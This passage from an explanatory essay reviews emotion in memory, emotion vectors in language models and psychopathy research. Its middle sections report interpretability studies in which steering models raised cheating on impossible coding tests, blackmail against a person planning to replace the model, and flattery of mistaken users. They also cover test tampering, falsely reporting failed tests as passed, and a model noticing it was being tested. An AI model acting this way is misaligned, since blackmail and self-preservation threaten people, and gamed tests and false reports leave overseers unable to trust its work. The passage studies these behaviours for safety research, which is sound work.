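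Emotional tags can also make some behavior worse. In the social simulation *Sentipolis* (2026), linking emotion to memory made characters more consistent from one meeting to the next, but the full system scored lower on empathy and on following social rules than versions with one emotional component removed.

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tested whether a stored emotion could improve the decisions of a small language model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Glover recorded the pattern of internal activity that emotional text produced in the model, then added part of that pattern back when the model chose between two paths. Earlier travellers had come to harm on the blue path and arrived safely on the red one. The model was strongly biased toward blue and toward whichever option came first.

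| What the model received | Chose the good path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The stored emotion pattern | 22% |
| The facts about the paths | 52% |
| Both | 80% |

Glover compares the model given only the facts to Damasio's patients, who knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway. The result is intriguing but tentative. Each figure comes from 40 usable answers, and the added pattern was so strong that about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. Adding an equally strong pattern with no emotional content would help show whether the emotion mattered or whether any disturbance would have weakened the model's preference for blue. Even if the result holds up, it shows only that a control signal can help a small model act on information it has, not that the model felt anything.

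### Sutskever's suggestion

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, has suggested that emotion does for people what a value function does in reinforcement learning. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning, Sutskever answered, "It should be some kind of a value function thing."

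He explained the appeal of value functions by describing how developers train models to solve long problems. In the simplest method, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade for its final answer, and the training then applies that grade to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. A value function could indicate much earlier that an approach was failing, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

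Sutskever later said, more cautiously, that evolution may have built in emotions that modulate the human value function. If emotion adjusts a value function, as when a low mood makes every prospect look worse, a system could have the function without the adjustment. This differs from the proposal that emotion is itself a value function, which would mean that any system with a value function already has what emotion provides.

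He told Patel that anything you can do with a value function you can also do without one, "just more slowly". He was talking about training AI, where more computing power can make up for slow learning. Slow learning is a bigger problem for people, who may get only one chance to learn that a cliff is dangerous.

Critics of the interview replied that the brain damage may have harmed the man's thinking as well as his emotions. If Sutskever had a patient like Elliot in mind, the research supports this objection, because vmPFC damage also seems to impair people's judgement of what things are worth. The critics also doubted that anyone who had lost all emotion could function at all.

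Sutskever also suggested that emotions are relatively simple, which may be why they remain useful in a world very different from the one they evolved in. Critics objected that emotions are not simple, because most people would struggle to explain how envy differs from jealousy or shame from guilt. That is weak evidence, since a simple mechanism can be hard to describe. A better objection is that emotions such as the hiker's fear do more than a single number can.

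### Whether choice requires emotion

If "emotion" means a feeling or a bodily response, existing machines are counterexamples to the claim that no agent can choose without it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s. The strongest program that Schaul and colleagues tested scored above the human level on 33 of 57 Atari games. It chose actions by estimating how much reward each would bring. These programs have no bodies, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything.

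An agent that has a goal can choose without feelings, as game-playing programs do. Designers give these programs a score to maximize, whereas nobody supplies a score for careers or friendships, so games leave open where goals come from in such cases. Emotion is also not needed to settle a choice between two pairs of socks, because a program that finds two options equally good can pick one at random.

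Agents built on language models handle tasks that are less clearly defined. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks involve choosing between designs, abandoning approaches that fail, and judging when the work is good enough. If these agents have no emotions, then emotions are not necessary even for fairly open-ended decisions.

Language models are a less clean test than chess programs, however, because they may have functional emotions. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that models did tasks best, with a 4.7% improvement, when researchers induced a moderately excited state, and did worse when the state was extreme. Stress hormones affect memory in the same upside-down U pattern, though this doesn't imply that the mechanisms are similar.

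Language models have also learned from the writing of people who have emotions. An agent that makes a backup before deleting files may be following a habit that people formed because they dreaded losing their work. Emotion may therefore have been needed to form the judgement that the agent imitates, even if the agent doesn't need emotion to make its decision. This doesn't apply to a chess program that learns only by playing against itself, but such a program is much weaker evidence about decisions in ordinary life.

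### What human-like memory would still require

Many AI systems store nearly everything and do most of their selecting when they retrieve it. When storage is cheap, they have less need for a signal that strengthens some memories from the start. Selection still saves computing power. In *ZenBrain*, Bering (2026) gave a language model questions about long chat histories. The model answered 52.2% correctly when it read the whole history and 47.7% when a component of a brain-inspired memory system picked out the relevant parts, but with the selected parts it read less than a hundredth as much text per question.

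People also turn separate experiences into general knowledge, but language models can do this badly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles, all of which it could solve without any memory. The system repeatedly condensed past solutions into notes for later use, and its accuracy fell even though correct solutions were available at every revision. One reason for such failures is that models group experiences that have little in common and then draw a lesson that fits none of them.

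Human learning also lasts, but *ATLAS* (2025) reports that a model with a memory like the one in Titans typically carries nothing it has learned over to an unrelated text once the memory is cleared. A more human-like memory would also let later events change the importance of earlier ones. *MEMOIR* does some of this by giving credit to memories that prove useful, but only after the system has retrieved them.

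People and AI systems differ most in what makes an event important to them. In AI systems, importance depends on a reward that developers choose, on statistical surprise, or on human judgements about what is emotionally moving. A person's arousal usually depends on what is at stake for that person. To reproduce this, a machine would need to have something at stake itself. Its memory might still not be more accurate, since arousal can also harm human memory.

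## Whether language models have emotions in any sense

The third premise of the argument about AI is that AI systems have no emotions. This is true of language models if "emotion" means a bodily response, because they have no bodies. The premise is harder to test if "emotion" means a feeling or a control signal. There is no accepted way to check whether a language model feels anything, but researchers can look inside one for control signals that affect its behaviour as emotions would. Many researchers call such signals *functional emotions*, a term that leaves open whether the model feels them.

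Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the most extensive search in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They studied one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How to find an emotion vector

As a language model reads or writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer updates in turn. Many concepts correspond to a direction, called a *vector*, in the space of these numbers. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

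Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics such as a delayed flight. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average for all the emotions:

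*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − *a*

Here *a*ₑ is the average for stories about emotion *e*, and *a* is the average for all 171 emotions. Suppose the model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 1 for stories about fear and 3 and 1 for all 171 emotions. The vector for fear would be (2, 0), because only the first average differs. Finally, the researchers removed from every vector the main patterns of activation from emotionally neutral dialogues.

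### What the vectors respond to

In new documents from other sources, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. But the vectors could have been responding to words typical of emotional passages, so the researchers tried a test in which only a number changed. A user told the model they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, activity just before the model's reply increased for the "afraid" vector and decreased for the "calm" vector. In another version, the user said they felt great and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was still more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so it reflected the danger rather than the user's cheerful mood.

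The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The direction along which the 171 vectors differed most accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which corresponds to valence. The next accounted for 15% and roughly separated calm, reflective states from intense ones, which corresponds to arousal. The researchers could compare these positions with people's ratings for 45 of the emotions.

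Two studies have repeated this part of the work on models that anyone can download. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method closely and again had Claude write 205,200 stories. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models and far fewer stories. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

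| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |

The valence result is solid, but the arousal result is not. Hollowell found the arousal correlation only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions, and so does not count it as replicated. In the smaller models, the correlation fell to about 0.2 or less when Apertus rather than Gemma wrote the stories. The version of Gemma 2 that Hollowell studied was trained only to predict text. The arrangement by valence can therefore arise without assistant training, and it seems to come from human writing.

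This arrangement may be easy to produce. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by it and expected that much simpler methods might find something similar. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's fixed representations of individual words, before the model had processed any context. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of fixed word representations can be used to identify the emotion in a text, even if the text never names it. For example, a story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife may not include the word "desperate", but it contains many words that often appear near it. A program may therefore be able to identify the emotion in a text with little more information than a dictionary contains. The Tylenol result is harder to explain in this way, since dictionaries don't list dangerous doses. The best evidence that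 the vectors matter comes from experiments that change them.

### What happens when researchers change the vectors

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the activations' usual length, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector one-twentieth that long.

The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this would raise the activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

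The researchers then tested the model for misconduct. In one set of tests, it had to write code that met requirements no honest solution could meet. One task called for a function that summed a list of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could pass by checking a few of them and applying a formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. Another test placed the model in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and gave it private information that it could use to blackmail the person responsible. This test used an early, unreleased version of the model because the released version too readily recognized that it was being tested.

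| Steering at strength 0.05 | Cheated on the list task | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 100% | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 100% | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating was about 5% with "desperate" subtracted at strength 0.1 and about 70% with it added at the same strength. With "calm" subtracted, the rate was about 65%, and with it added, about 10%.

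The change did not always show in the model's text. Subtracting "calm" produced text with capitals, self-interruptions and open questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat. But when "desperate" was added, the model could cheat just as readily while its written reasoning stayed composed.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but when a lot was added, the model told the whole company the secret, so it could no longer use it as blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is positive or negative does not alone explain the results. In conversations with users who held mistaken beliefs, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter or agree with them. For example,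 the model normally disagreed politely with a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future, but it praised the paintings as a gift when "loving" was added. Subtracting these vectors made replies harsher, as did adding "afraid", "angry" or "desperate".

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic does not release its models' internal numbers. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on open models in *Breaking Bad*. On one coding task with contradictory tests, Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a desperation vector lowered this to 64%. A random vector made no difference, but a vector for nostalgia lowered the rate to 83%, so part of the effect may have little to do with desperation.

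A vector that the researchers call "task badness" worked better, lowering the rate to 39%. They made it from stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories contained no emotional words and no examples of cheating. The vector also reduced cheating in two other models. But in one of them, Gemma-4-31B, neither vector had any effect on a task whose instructions left it unclear whether using a competitor's file was cheating. The steering in Qwen was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before the model cheats, so these vectors probably explain only some of the cheating that happens without steering.

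Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, had earlier traced emotional expression to particular components of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply weakened the internal signal for an emotion, and switching off many more had little further effect. Adjusting the components they had found made the model express a chosen emotion in 99.65% of test replies, compared with 98.96% when they simply asked for the emotion. The study provides evidence about how a model comes to sound angry, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether anger changes what the model does.

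### Whether the states last

Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When Claude writes a story, for instance, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Claude has one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no set specific to the assistant.

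They also searched for a lasting emotional state that the model might not be expressing. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed their emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with 7% expected by chance. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

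A language model may not need a lasting emotional state, because it can look back at the earlier text whenever it produces a new token. It could reconstruct the same emotion each time, somewhat like a person who rereads a quarrel before writing each reply. This might explain why Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw "task badness" rise gradually in Qwen over the ten turns before it cheated, then fall back once it had tampered with the tests. The failures were in the text throughout, so the rise doesn't show that the model carried a mood from one turn to the next.

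### Emotions, situations or roles

The vectors might represent situations that people tend to describe in emotional language. The astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris (2026) makes this case in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, using Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that assessment, vectors for positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions made it deliberate. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. Likewise, the "desperate" vector may represent a situation in which an agent is running out of options.

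Peiris also cites an episode in which the model could not prove a theorem. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trick, and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. This is only weak evidence against functional emotions, because people also feel relieved and satisfied when they wrongly think they have solved a problem. The Qwen experiments are slight evidence for them. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split "task badness" into a part that overlapped with emotion vectors and a part that did not. Subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, while subtracting the other part at the same strength lowered it only to 70%. But if emotion vectors are themselves proxies for situations, as Peiris argues, this result is also inconclusive. Peiris proposes checking whether the emotion vectors are active when a model conceals what it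 has done. If they are inactive, anyone who monitors a model through them will miss some of its worst conduct.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that an emotion has to reorganize how a mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares action. They see nothing like this in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the next word as any other feature of the text would. They also point out that the same human emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions, whereas Claude has one consistent vector for each emotion.

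The second point is not persuasive, because averaging 1,200 stories yields a single vector however much the individual cases vary. The first is stronger, but later evidence weakens it. With moderate steering, Qwen recognized that the tests were contradictory as often as before, but the steering changed how long it kept trying honest solutions before it cheated. This looks like a change in motivation. However, none of these experiments measured whether the vectors narrow a model's attention.

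In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) asks whether the states found so far play the role of valence. They meet the easier criteria, since they range from positive to negative, vary in strength and arise predictably in suitable situations. But pain and pleasure also make people seek less or more of something, including the state itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. The closest evidence Williams reviews is a study by Ren and colleagues, in which models could end conversations and were more likely to end the kinds they tended to rate as making them less happy. Williams replies that the models may simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the ratings and the exits.

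Williams's other main doubt is whose emotions these are. An actor who plays an injured man keeps track of the man's pain without being in pain. Since Claude uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters in stories, the vectors may be closer to beliefs about what a character feels than to emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the best evidence as being about concepts of emotion, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the model is playing a character, but answer that it carries out its tasks as that character, so the character's emotions affect what it does. This is a good answer for someone worried about blackmail. The distinction still matters in practice because a state that belongs to a role should change when the model takes on a different role.

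People in a bad mood recall more bad events and read ambiguous signs more pessimistically. Williams points out that none of the three main studies in the review tested whether a model's emotion vectors have these effects. The evidence so far links the vectors to a model's preferences and actions, but hardly at all to what it retrieves from memory.

If "emotion" means a control signal, the third premise is probably false of at least some current models. They contain signals that respond to danger or failure and shift behaviour in roughly the way fear or desperation would shift a person's. The signals do this even if we call them representations of situations. The premise could still be true if an emotion must also belong to the model itself or reorganize its attention.

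### Whether a model feels anything

None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its study, states this explicitly. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who took part in the research, has described finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added that he did not know what that meant.

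Some people say that models have no emotions because emotions have to be felt. Nerantzi, for example, takes guilt and compassion to be felt states, and William James's theory also requires a body. On either view, a vector for fear might not be fear even if it controlled everything the model did.

Goldenberg and Gross do not think emotions require arousal or conscious feeling. They would accept that a system has emotions if its processing changed in the right ways. Their example is a threatened group, which has no body but whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up. Ordinary usage gives their view some support, since people say that a man can be angry without realizing it. If he can, showing that a machine feels nothing would not be enough to show that it has no emotions.

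A model's own statements are poor evidence about its feelings. Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. Williams notes that this question presupposes that models can be happy and may prompt them to answer as if they can. A denial is little better evidence, because developers can train a model to give one.

Whether language models feel emotions may matter less than it seems to the argument that a lack of feeling makes AI dangerous. Amygdala stimulation improved patients' memory without any reported feeling, and steering changed how often Claude cheated, whether or not it felt anything. A lack of feeling would make AI dangerous only if feeling restrains behavior in a way that an unfelt signal cannot.

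### Emotion as a cause of misconduct

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model behaved best when researchers removed the "desperate" signal. That signal did more to encourage blackmail than to restrain it, although the argument treats emotion as a restraint. A model with no such signal might have been safer in that test.

Other signals did restrain harmful behavior. Removing "nervous" made the model confident and untroubled by the harm it was about to do, much like the machine Thierry fears. Adding "calm" had the opposite effect, although calmness might sound the same as a lack of nerves. The "angry" vector was active while Claude considered, and then refused, a request to get more money out of young people who appeared to have gambling problems. This is only a correlation, and adding anger in the blackmail test made Claude's behavior worse, but it suggests that the same emotion could accompany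 both good and bad conduct.

It may also be hard to remove a harmful signal without losing something useful. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues lowered Qwen's cheating to 39% by subtracting "task badness". Doubling the strength of the subtraction stopped the cheating completely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after receiving a message that the test had failed.

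## What psychopathy is and how far it involves missing emotion

The fourth premise of the argument about AI compares an agent without emotions to a psychopath. The comparison assumes that psychopaths do harm because they have little emotion, at least of the kinds that restrain other people. Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, puts a common view strongly by calling psychopathy "perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder". Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports that view and about what causes psychopathy.

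### The Psychopathy Checklist

The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed with criminals in mind. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital file and scores 20 items. Each item scores 0 for no evidence of the trait, 1 for some and 2 for pervasive evidence, for a maximum of 40. Most of the items belong to one of two factors, and each factor has two parts, or facets. Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata (2025), in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, describe them as follows.

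| Factor | Facet | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, deceitfulness |
| 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Impulsivity, irresponsibility, lack of long-term goals |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour, antisocial acts in adolescence and adulthood |

Researchers usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, though some use 25. They often compare people at or above the cut-off with people who score 20 or less and leave out everyone in between. About 1.2% of adults in the general population have high scores, compared with up to 25% of prisoners.

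People with the same total can differ a lot in their emotional traits. Factor 1 has eight items, worth up to 16 points, so a person with full marks on everything else needs only 6 points from Factor 1 to reach 30. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) tested 804 men in American prisons, 178 of whom scored at least 30. These 178 men had Factor 1 scores ranging from 8 to 16.

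The DSM-5-TR, the manual that American psychiatrists use, lists antisocial personality disorder as a diagnosis, but not psychopathy. The disorder is a pattern of violating other people's rights that includes deceit, impulsivity, aggression and lack of remorse. Someone can have it without being charming, grandiose or low in empathy. Its criteria resemble Factor 2 more than Factor 1, so a prisoner may well meet them and still score low on the emotional traits relevant to comparing AI with psychopaths.

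Some researchers think that crime should not be part of the definition. Their main alternative, the triarchic model, describes psychopathy in terms of boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness means staying calm under stress and dominating others, and a bold person may be a successful surgeon. Meanness means callousness and lack of attachment, and disinhibition means poor impulse control.

The checklist score also partly reflects how unfeeling a person seems, because raters give points for a lack of empathy and remorse. Anyone with a high score has probably already struck a rater as unfeeling, so researchers have to measure the person's emotions in some other way to find out whether the rater was right.

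### Low fear

Most children learn not to steal partly because adults punish them for it. The next time they are tempted, they expect punishment, feel afraid and hold back. The psychologist David Lykken proposed that some people have a fearless temperament that interferes with this learning. Punishment leaves them with little fear, so they do the same thing again and never fully learn the rule. Lykken suggested that heroes and psychopaths may share this fearlessness, and he did not think it inevitably leads to crime.

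The main test of this account measures how much people sweat while they wait for something unpleasant. Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025), in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, review studies in which offenders with high psychopathy scores had weaker sweat responses than other offenders while they waited for an electric shock or a loud noise. In some studies they also responded less to the shock or noise itself.

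Bertoldi and colleagues gave a similar test to 1,082 children aged nine and ten. The children watched numbers count down from 12, one per second, and at zero they heard a one-second burst of noise at 105 decibels. Parents rated the children whose skin responded less as bolder, both at the time and five years later, but not as meaner or more disinhibited. When the children rated themselves at 14 or 15, however, those who had responded less rated themselves as both bolder and meaner. Weak fear thus seems to go with boldness more reliably than with callousness, which makes it a less convincing explanation of why psychopaths hurt people.

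Weak responses to threat do not show that a person feels no fear. In 2016 Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues reviewed the research and separated automatic reactions to threat, such as sweating and startling, from the conscious experience of fear. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (Ramos, Lomba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found much less robust evidence for reduced conscious fear in psychopaths than for weaker automatic reactions. If that is right, psychopathy weakens the bodily response to threat, but the feeling of fear may be largely intact.

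### The violence inhibition mechanism

The psychologist James Blair proposed a more specific fault. Suppose one child hits another to get a toy, and the second child starts to cry. On Blair's account, the frightened face and the crying activate the first child's amygdala, which acts through deeper brain regions to make the child freeze and stop hitting. After this happens a few times, the child associates hitting with the other's distress, and even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. Blair called the system that halts the attack the *violence inhibition mechanism*. In psychopaths, another person's distress has too little effect on this system, so they don't stop when the victim cries and don't learn to dislike the idea of causing harm.

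In the key experiment, cited in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022), Blair and colleagues (1997) measured the skin responses of psychopaths and other people to distressing, threatening and neutral pictures. Psychopaths responded less than others to the pictures of people in distress, but about as much to the threatening ones. If they were fearless in general, they should have responded less to the threatening pictures too. But a picture of a threat can't hurt anyone, and psychopaths do respond less than others when they expect a real shock, so Lykken and Blair could both be partly right.

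Evidence from the brain is less consistent. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues report that some studies link Factor 1 traits to weak amygdala responses to other people's distress, while others do not find a weak amygdala response in psychopathy. Factor 2 traits may go with an overactive amygdala and a quick temper. A study that selects people by their total score could therefore mix people who react too little with people who react too much, and find no average difference.

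*The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a Finnish study whose result is particularly hard to reconcile with Blair's account. When 19 psychopathic offenders saw and heard other people's emotional expressions, brain regions involved in movement and bodily sensation responded less than usual to almost every expression. The exception was crying, to which Blair would most expect a weak response. However, 19 people are too few to show that the response to crying was normal, and Blair's account is mainly about the amygdala, not these regions.

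### Response modulation

The psychologist Joseph Newman thought that psychopaths who are pursuing a goal often have trouble shifting their attention to anything outside it, including signs of danger. He called this a problem of *response modulation*. They are like a hiker so determined to reach the summit before dark that he doesn't notice a growl that would frighten anyone who was listening. In terms of Simon's theory of emotion, psychopaths have an alarm, but it fails to interrupt what they are doing.

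The key experiments test passive avoidance, which means learning to withhold an action that brings punishment. In a typical task, numbers appear on a screen one at a time. Pressing a button wins money for some numbers and loses money for others, and players have to learn when not to press. Psychopaths press too often for the losing numbers. Lykken would say the prospect of losing does not frighten them enough. But Ramos and colleagues report that the problem is worst when the task makes people focus on rewards, and smaller when it makes them focus on avoiding punishment. A general lack of fear should cause trouble in both situations.

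Newman's account explains this result better than Lykken's. It has more difficulty explaining Blair's experiment, in which psychopaths presumably paid attention to both the threatening and the distressing pictures, yet responded weakly only to the distressing ones. Researchers have not settled the matter, and because psychopaths differ so much from one another, a single account may not fit them all.

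Neither account describes a person without emotions, but the choice between them affects what psychopaths can tell us about life without emotion. If Blair is right, psychopaths lack the effect of a particular control signal that other people's distress would normally set off. If Newman is right, they may have the usual emotions, but not at the moments when an emotion would stop them.

### What studies of empathy have found

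Empathy has several parts, and a person can have some without others. *Affective empathy* is sharing another person's emotion, *cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels, and *empathic concern* is caring about another person's welfare. A nurse may care about a patient without sharing the patient's pain, and a swindler may understand a victim well without caring about them. Many researchers count empathic concern as a kind of affective empathy, which makes their results harder to interpret.

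The largest meta-analysis supports the usual view in a mild form. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined studies of 142,692 people. In the group comparisons, 2,065 people with high levels of psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than 2,438 others on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. Antisocial groups showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.43 lower on cognitive empathy and only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. The researchers removed highly psychopathic people from these antisocial groups where they could.

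A difference of 0.40 is modest. If scores follow a normal curve, about a third of highly psychopathic people have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group. The link was strongest for the callous traits, which correlated with affective empathy at about −0.34. Boldness had no reliable relationship with cognitive empathy, which may help explain how some psychopaths charm and manipulate people.

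Radecki and colleagues found a similar division among their 804 prisoners. The men filled in a questionnaire with seven statements about feeling concern for unfortunate people and seven about trying to see things from another's point of view. Men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern, and men with higher Factor 2 scores reported less perspective-taking, even after the researchers adjusted each result for the other scale. The 178 men with high total scores reported less of both than the 289 men with low scores, but the two groups no longer differed reliably in perspective-taking once the researchers took concern into account. Psychopaths may take other people's point of view less often partly because they care less about other people.

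By contrast, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science, and three colleagues concluded in 2025 that there was little evidence that psychopaths have less empathy than other people. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, they reviewed 66 studies that used Hare's checklists, with a total of 5,711 participants. The studies measured empathy with questionnaires and other tools, or tested whether people could recognize emotions in faces and other non-verbal signals. Of the 1,672 results reported, 1,490 (89.11%) were not statistically significant.

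### Why the results disagree

Part of the answer is that Campos and colleagues included many studies in which people rated their own psychopathy, while Larsen and colleagues included only studies that used the checklist. Burghart and Mier show how much the choice of measure can matter. They combined studies that used the same questionnaire as Radecki and colleagues and calculated how empathic concern correlated with different measures of psychopathy.

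| Measure of psychopathy | Who does the rating | Correlation with empathic concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hare's checklists, Factor 1 | A trained rater | −0.02 |
| Hare's checklists, Factor 2 | A trained rater | 0.02 |
| Levenson scale, primary psychopathy | The person | −0.49 |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory, coldheartedness | The person | −0.51 |
| Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, meanness | The person | −0.62 |

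The strong correlations are partly circular. One item on the triarchic questionnaire is "How other people feel is important to me", which could also appear on an empathy questionnaire. Someone who disagrees with it will probably also deny feeling concern for the unfortunate. The figures for the checklist avoid this problem, but each comes from only six results. The 95% confidence interval for Factor 1 runs from −0.29 to 0.26, so a moderate link is still possible. The study by Radecki and colleagues is valuable because it is large and did find a link between raters' scores and what the men said about themselves.

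People may misreport their own empathy. Prisoners have reasons to make a good impression, although Campos and colleagues cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits do not generally hide their faults and may even exaggerate them. Performance tests avoid this problem, and they mostly showed smaller deficits than questionnaires did in Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis. People with high levels of psychopathy did not do significantly worse than others on tests of cognitive empathy. But people with more callous traits tended to score lower on tests of affective empathy, so circular questionnaires can't explain the whole link.

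Naming the emotion in a photograph mostly requires cognitive empathy, and people can do it well without caring about the person shown. Many of the null results in the 2025 review may therefore come from testing abilities that psychopaths were unlikely to lack.

Counting null results is also a poor way to measure an effect. A null result means that a study found no statistically significant difference, which often happens when the difference is real but the study is small. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. By a rough calculation, about 83% of studies that size would produce a null result even if there were a real difference as large as the one Campos and colleagues found for cognitive empathy. For the larger difference they found in affective empathy, a little over half would.

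So 89% is roughly what we would expect if most of the differences were very small, but it is hard to reconcile with a moderate deficit in every kind of empathy. If there were no differences at all, about 5% of the results, or 84, would have been significant by chance. More than twice that many were significant, though the excess could have come from researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one.

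Larsen and colleagues have a stronger argument than the overall count. If a deficit is real, studies with more statistical power should detect it more often. Yet 89.29% of the results from high-powered studies were null, compared with 81.45% from low-powered ones. This could happen if small studies were more likely to be published when they found something, or if larger studies tested more outcomes on which nobody expected a difference.

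Selective reporting has distorted the neighbouring field of research into the brain structure of psychopaths. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* reports that 64.1% of 791 results in the original studies were null, but the average share of null results in 45 review articles was only 8.99%. Another systematic review, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues' *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), found mostly null relationships in a part of the brain that overlaps with the vmPFC. Radecki and colleagues did find differences in brain structure, but these were mostly increases in cortical surface area, whereas earlier work had led them to expect reductions.

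Meta-analyses of empathy may have a milder version of this problem. Campos and colleagues found no sign of publication bias when they compared groups with high and low psychopathy. But they left out 117 of the 541 eligible reports from their database search because the reports lacked the necessary data and the original researchers did not supply them. Researchers often report a null result only as "not significant", so the excluded reports probably had a higher share of null results than the included ones. Larsen and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis because about half of the results would have been missing or based on guesswork.

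This evidence best fits a modest reduction in empathic concern, found mainly in people with callous traits. The 2025 review is a good reason not to assume, as courts sometimes do, that a particular person with a high score lacks empathy. It doesn't show that psychopaths have as much empathy as everyone else.

### Empathy on request

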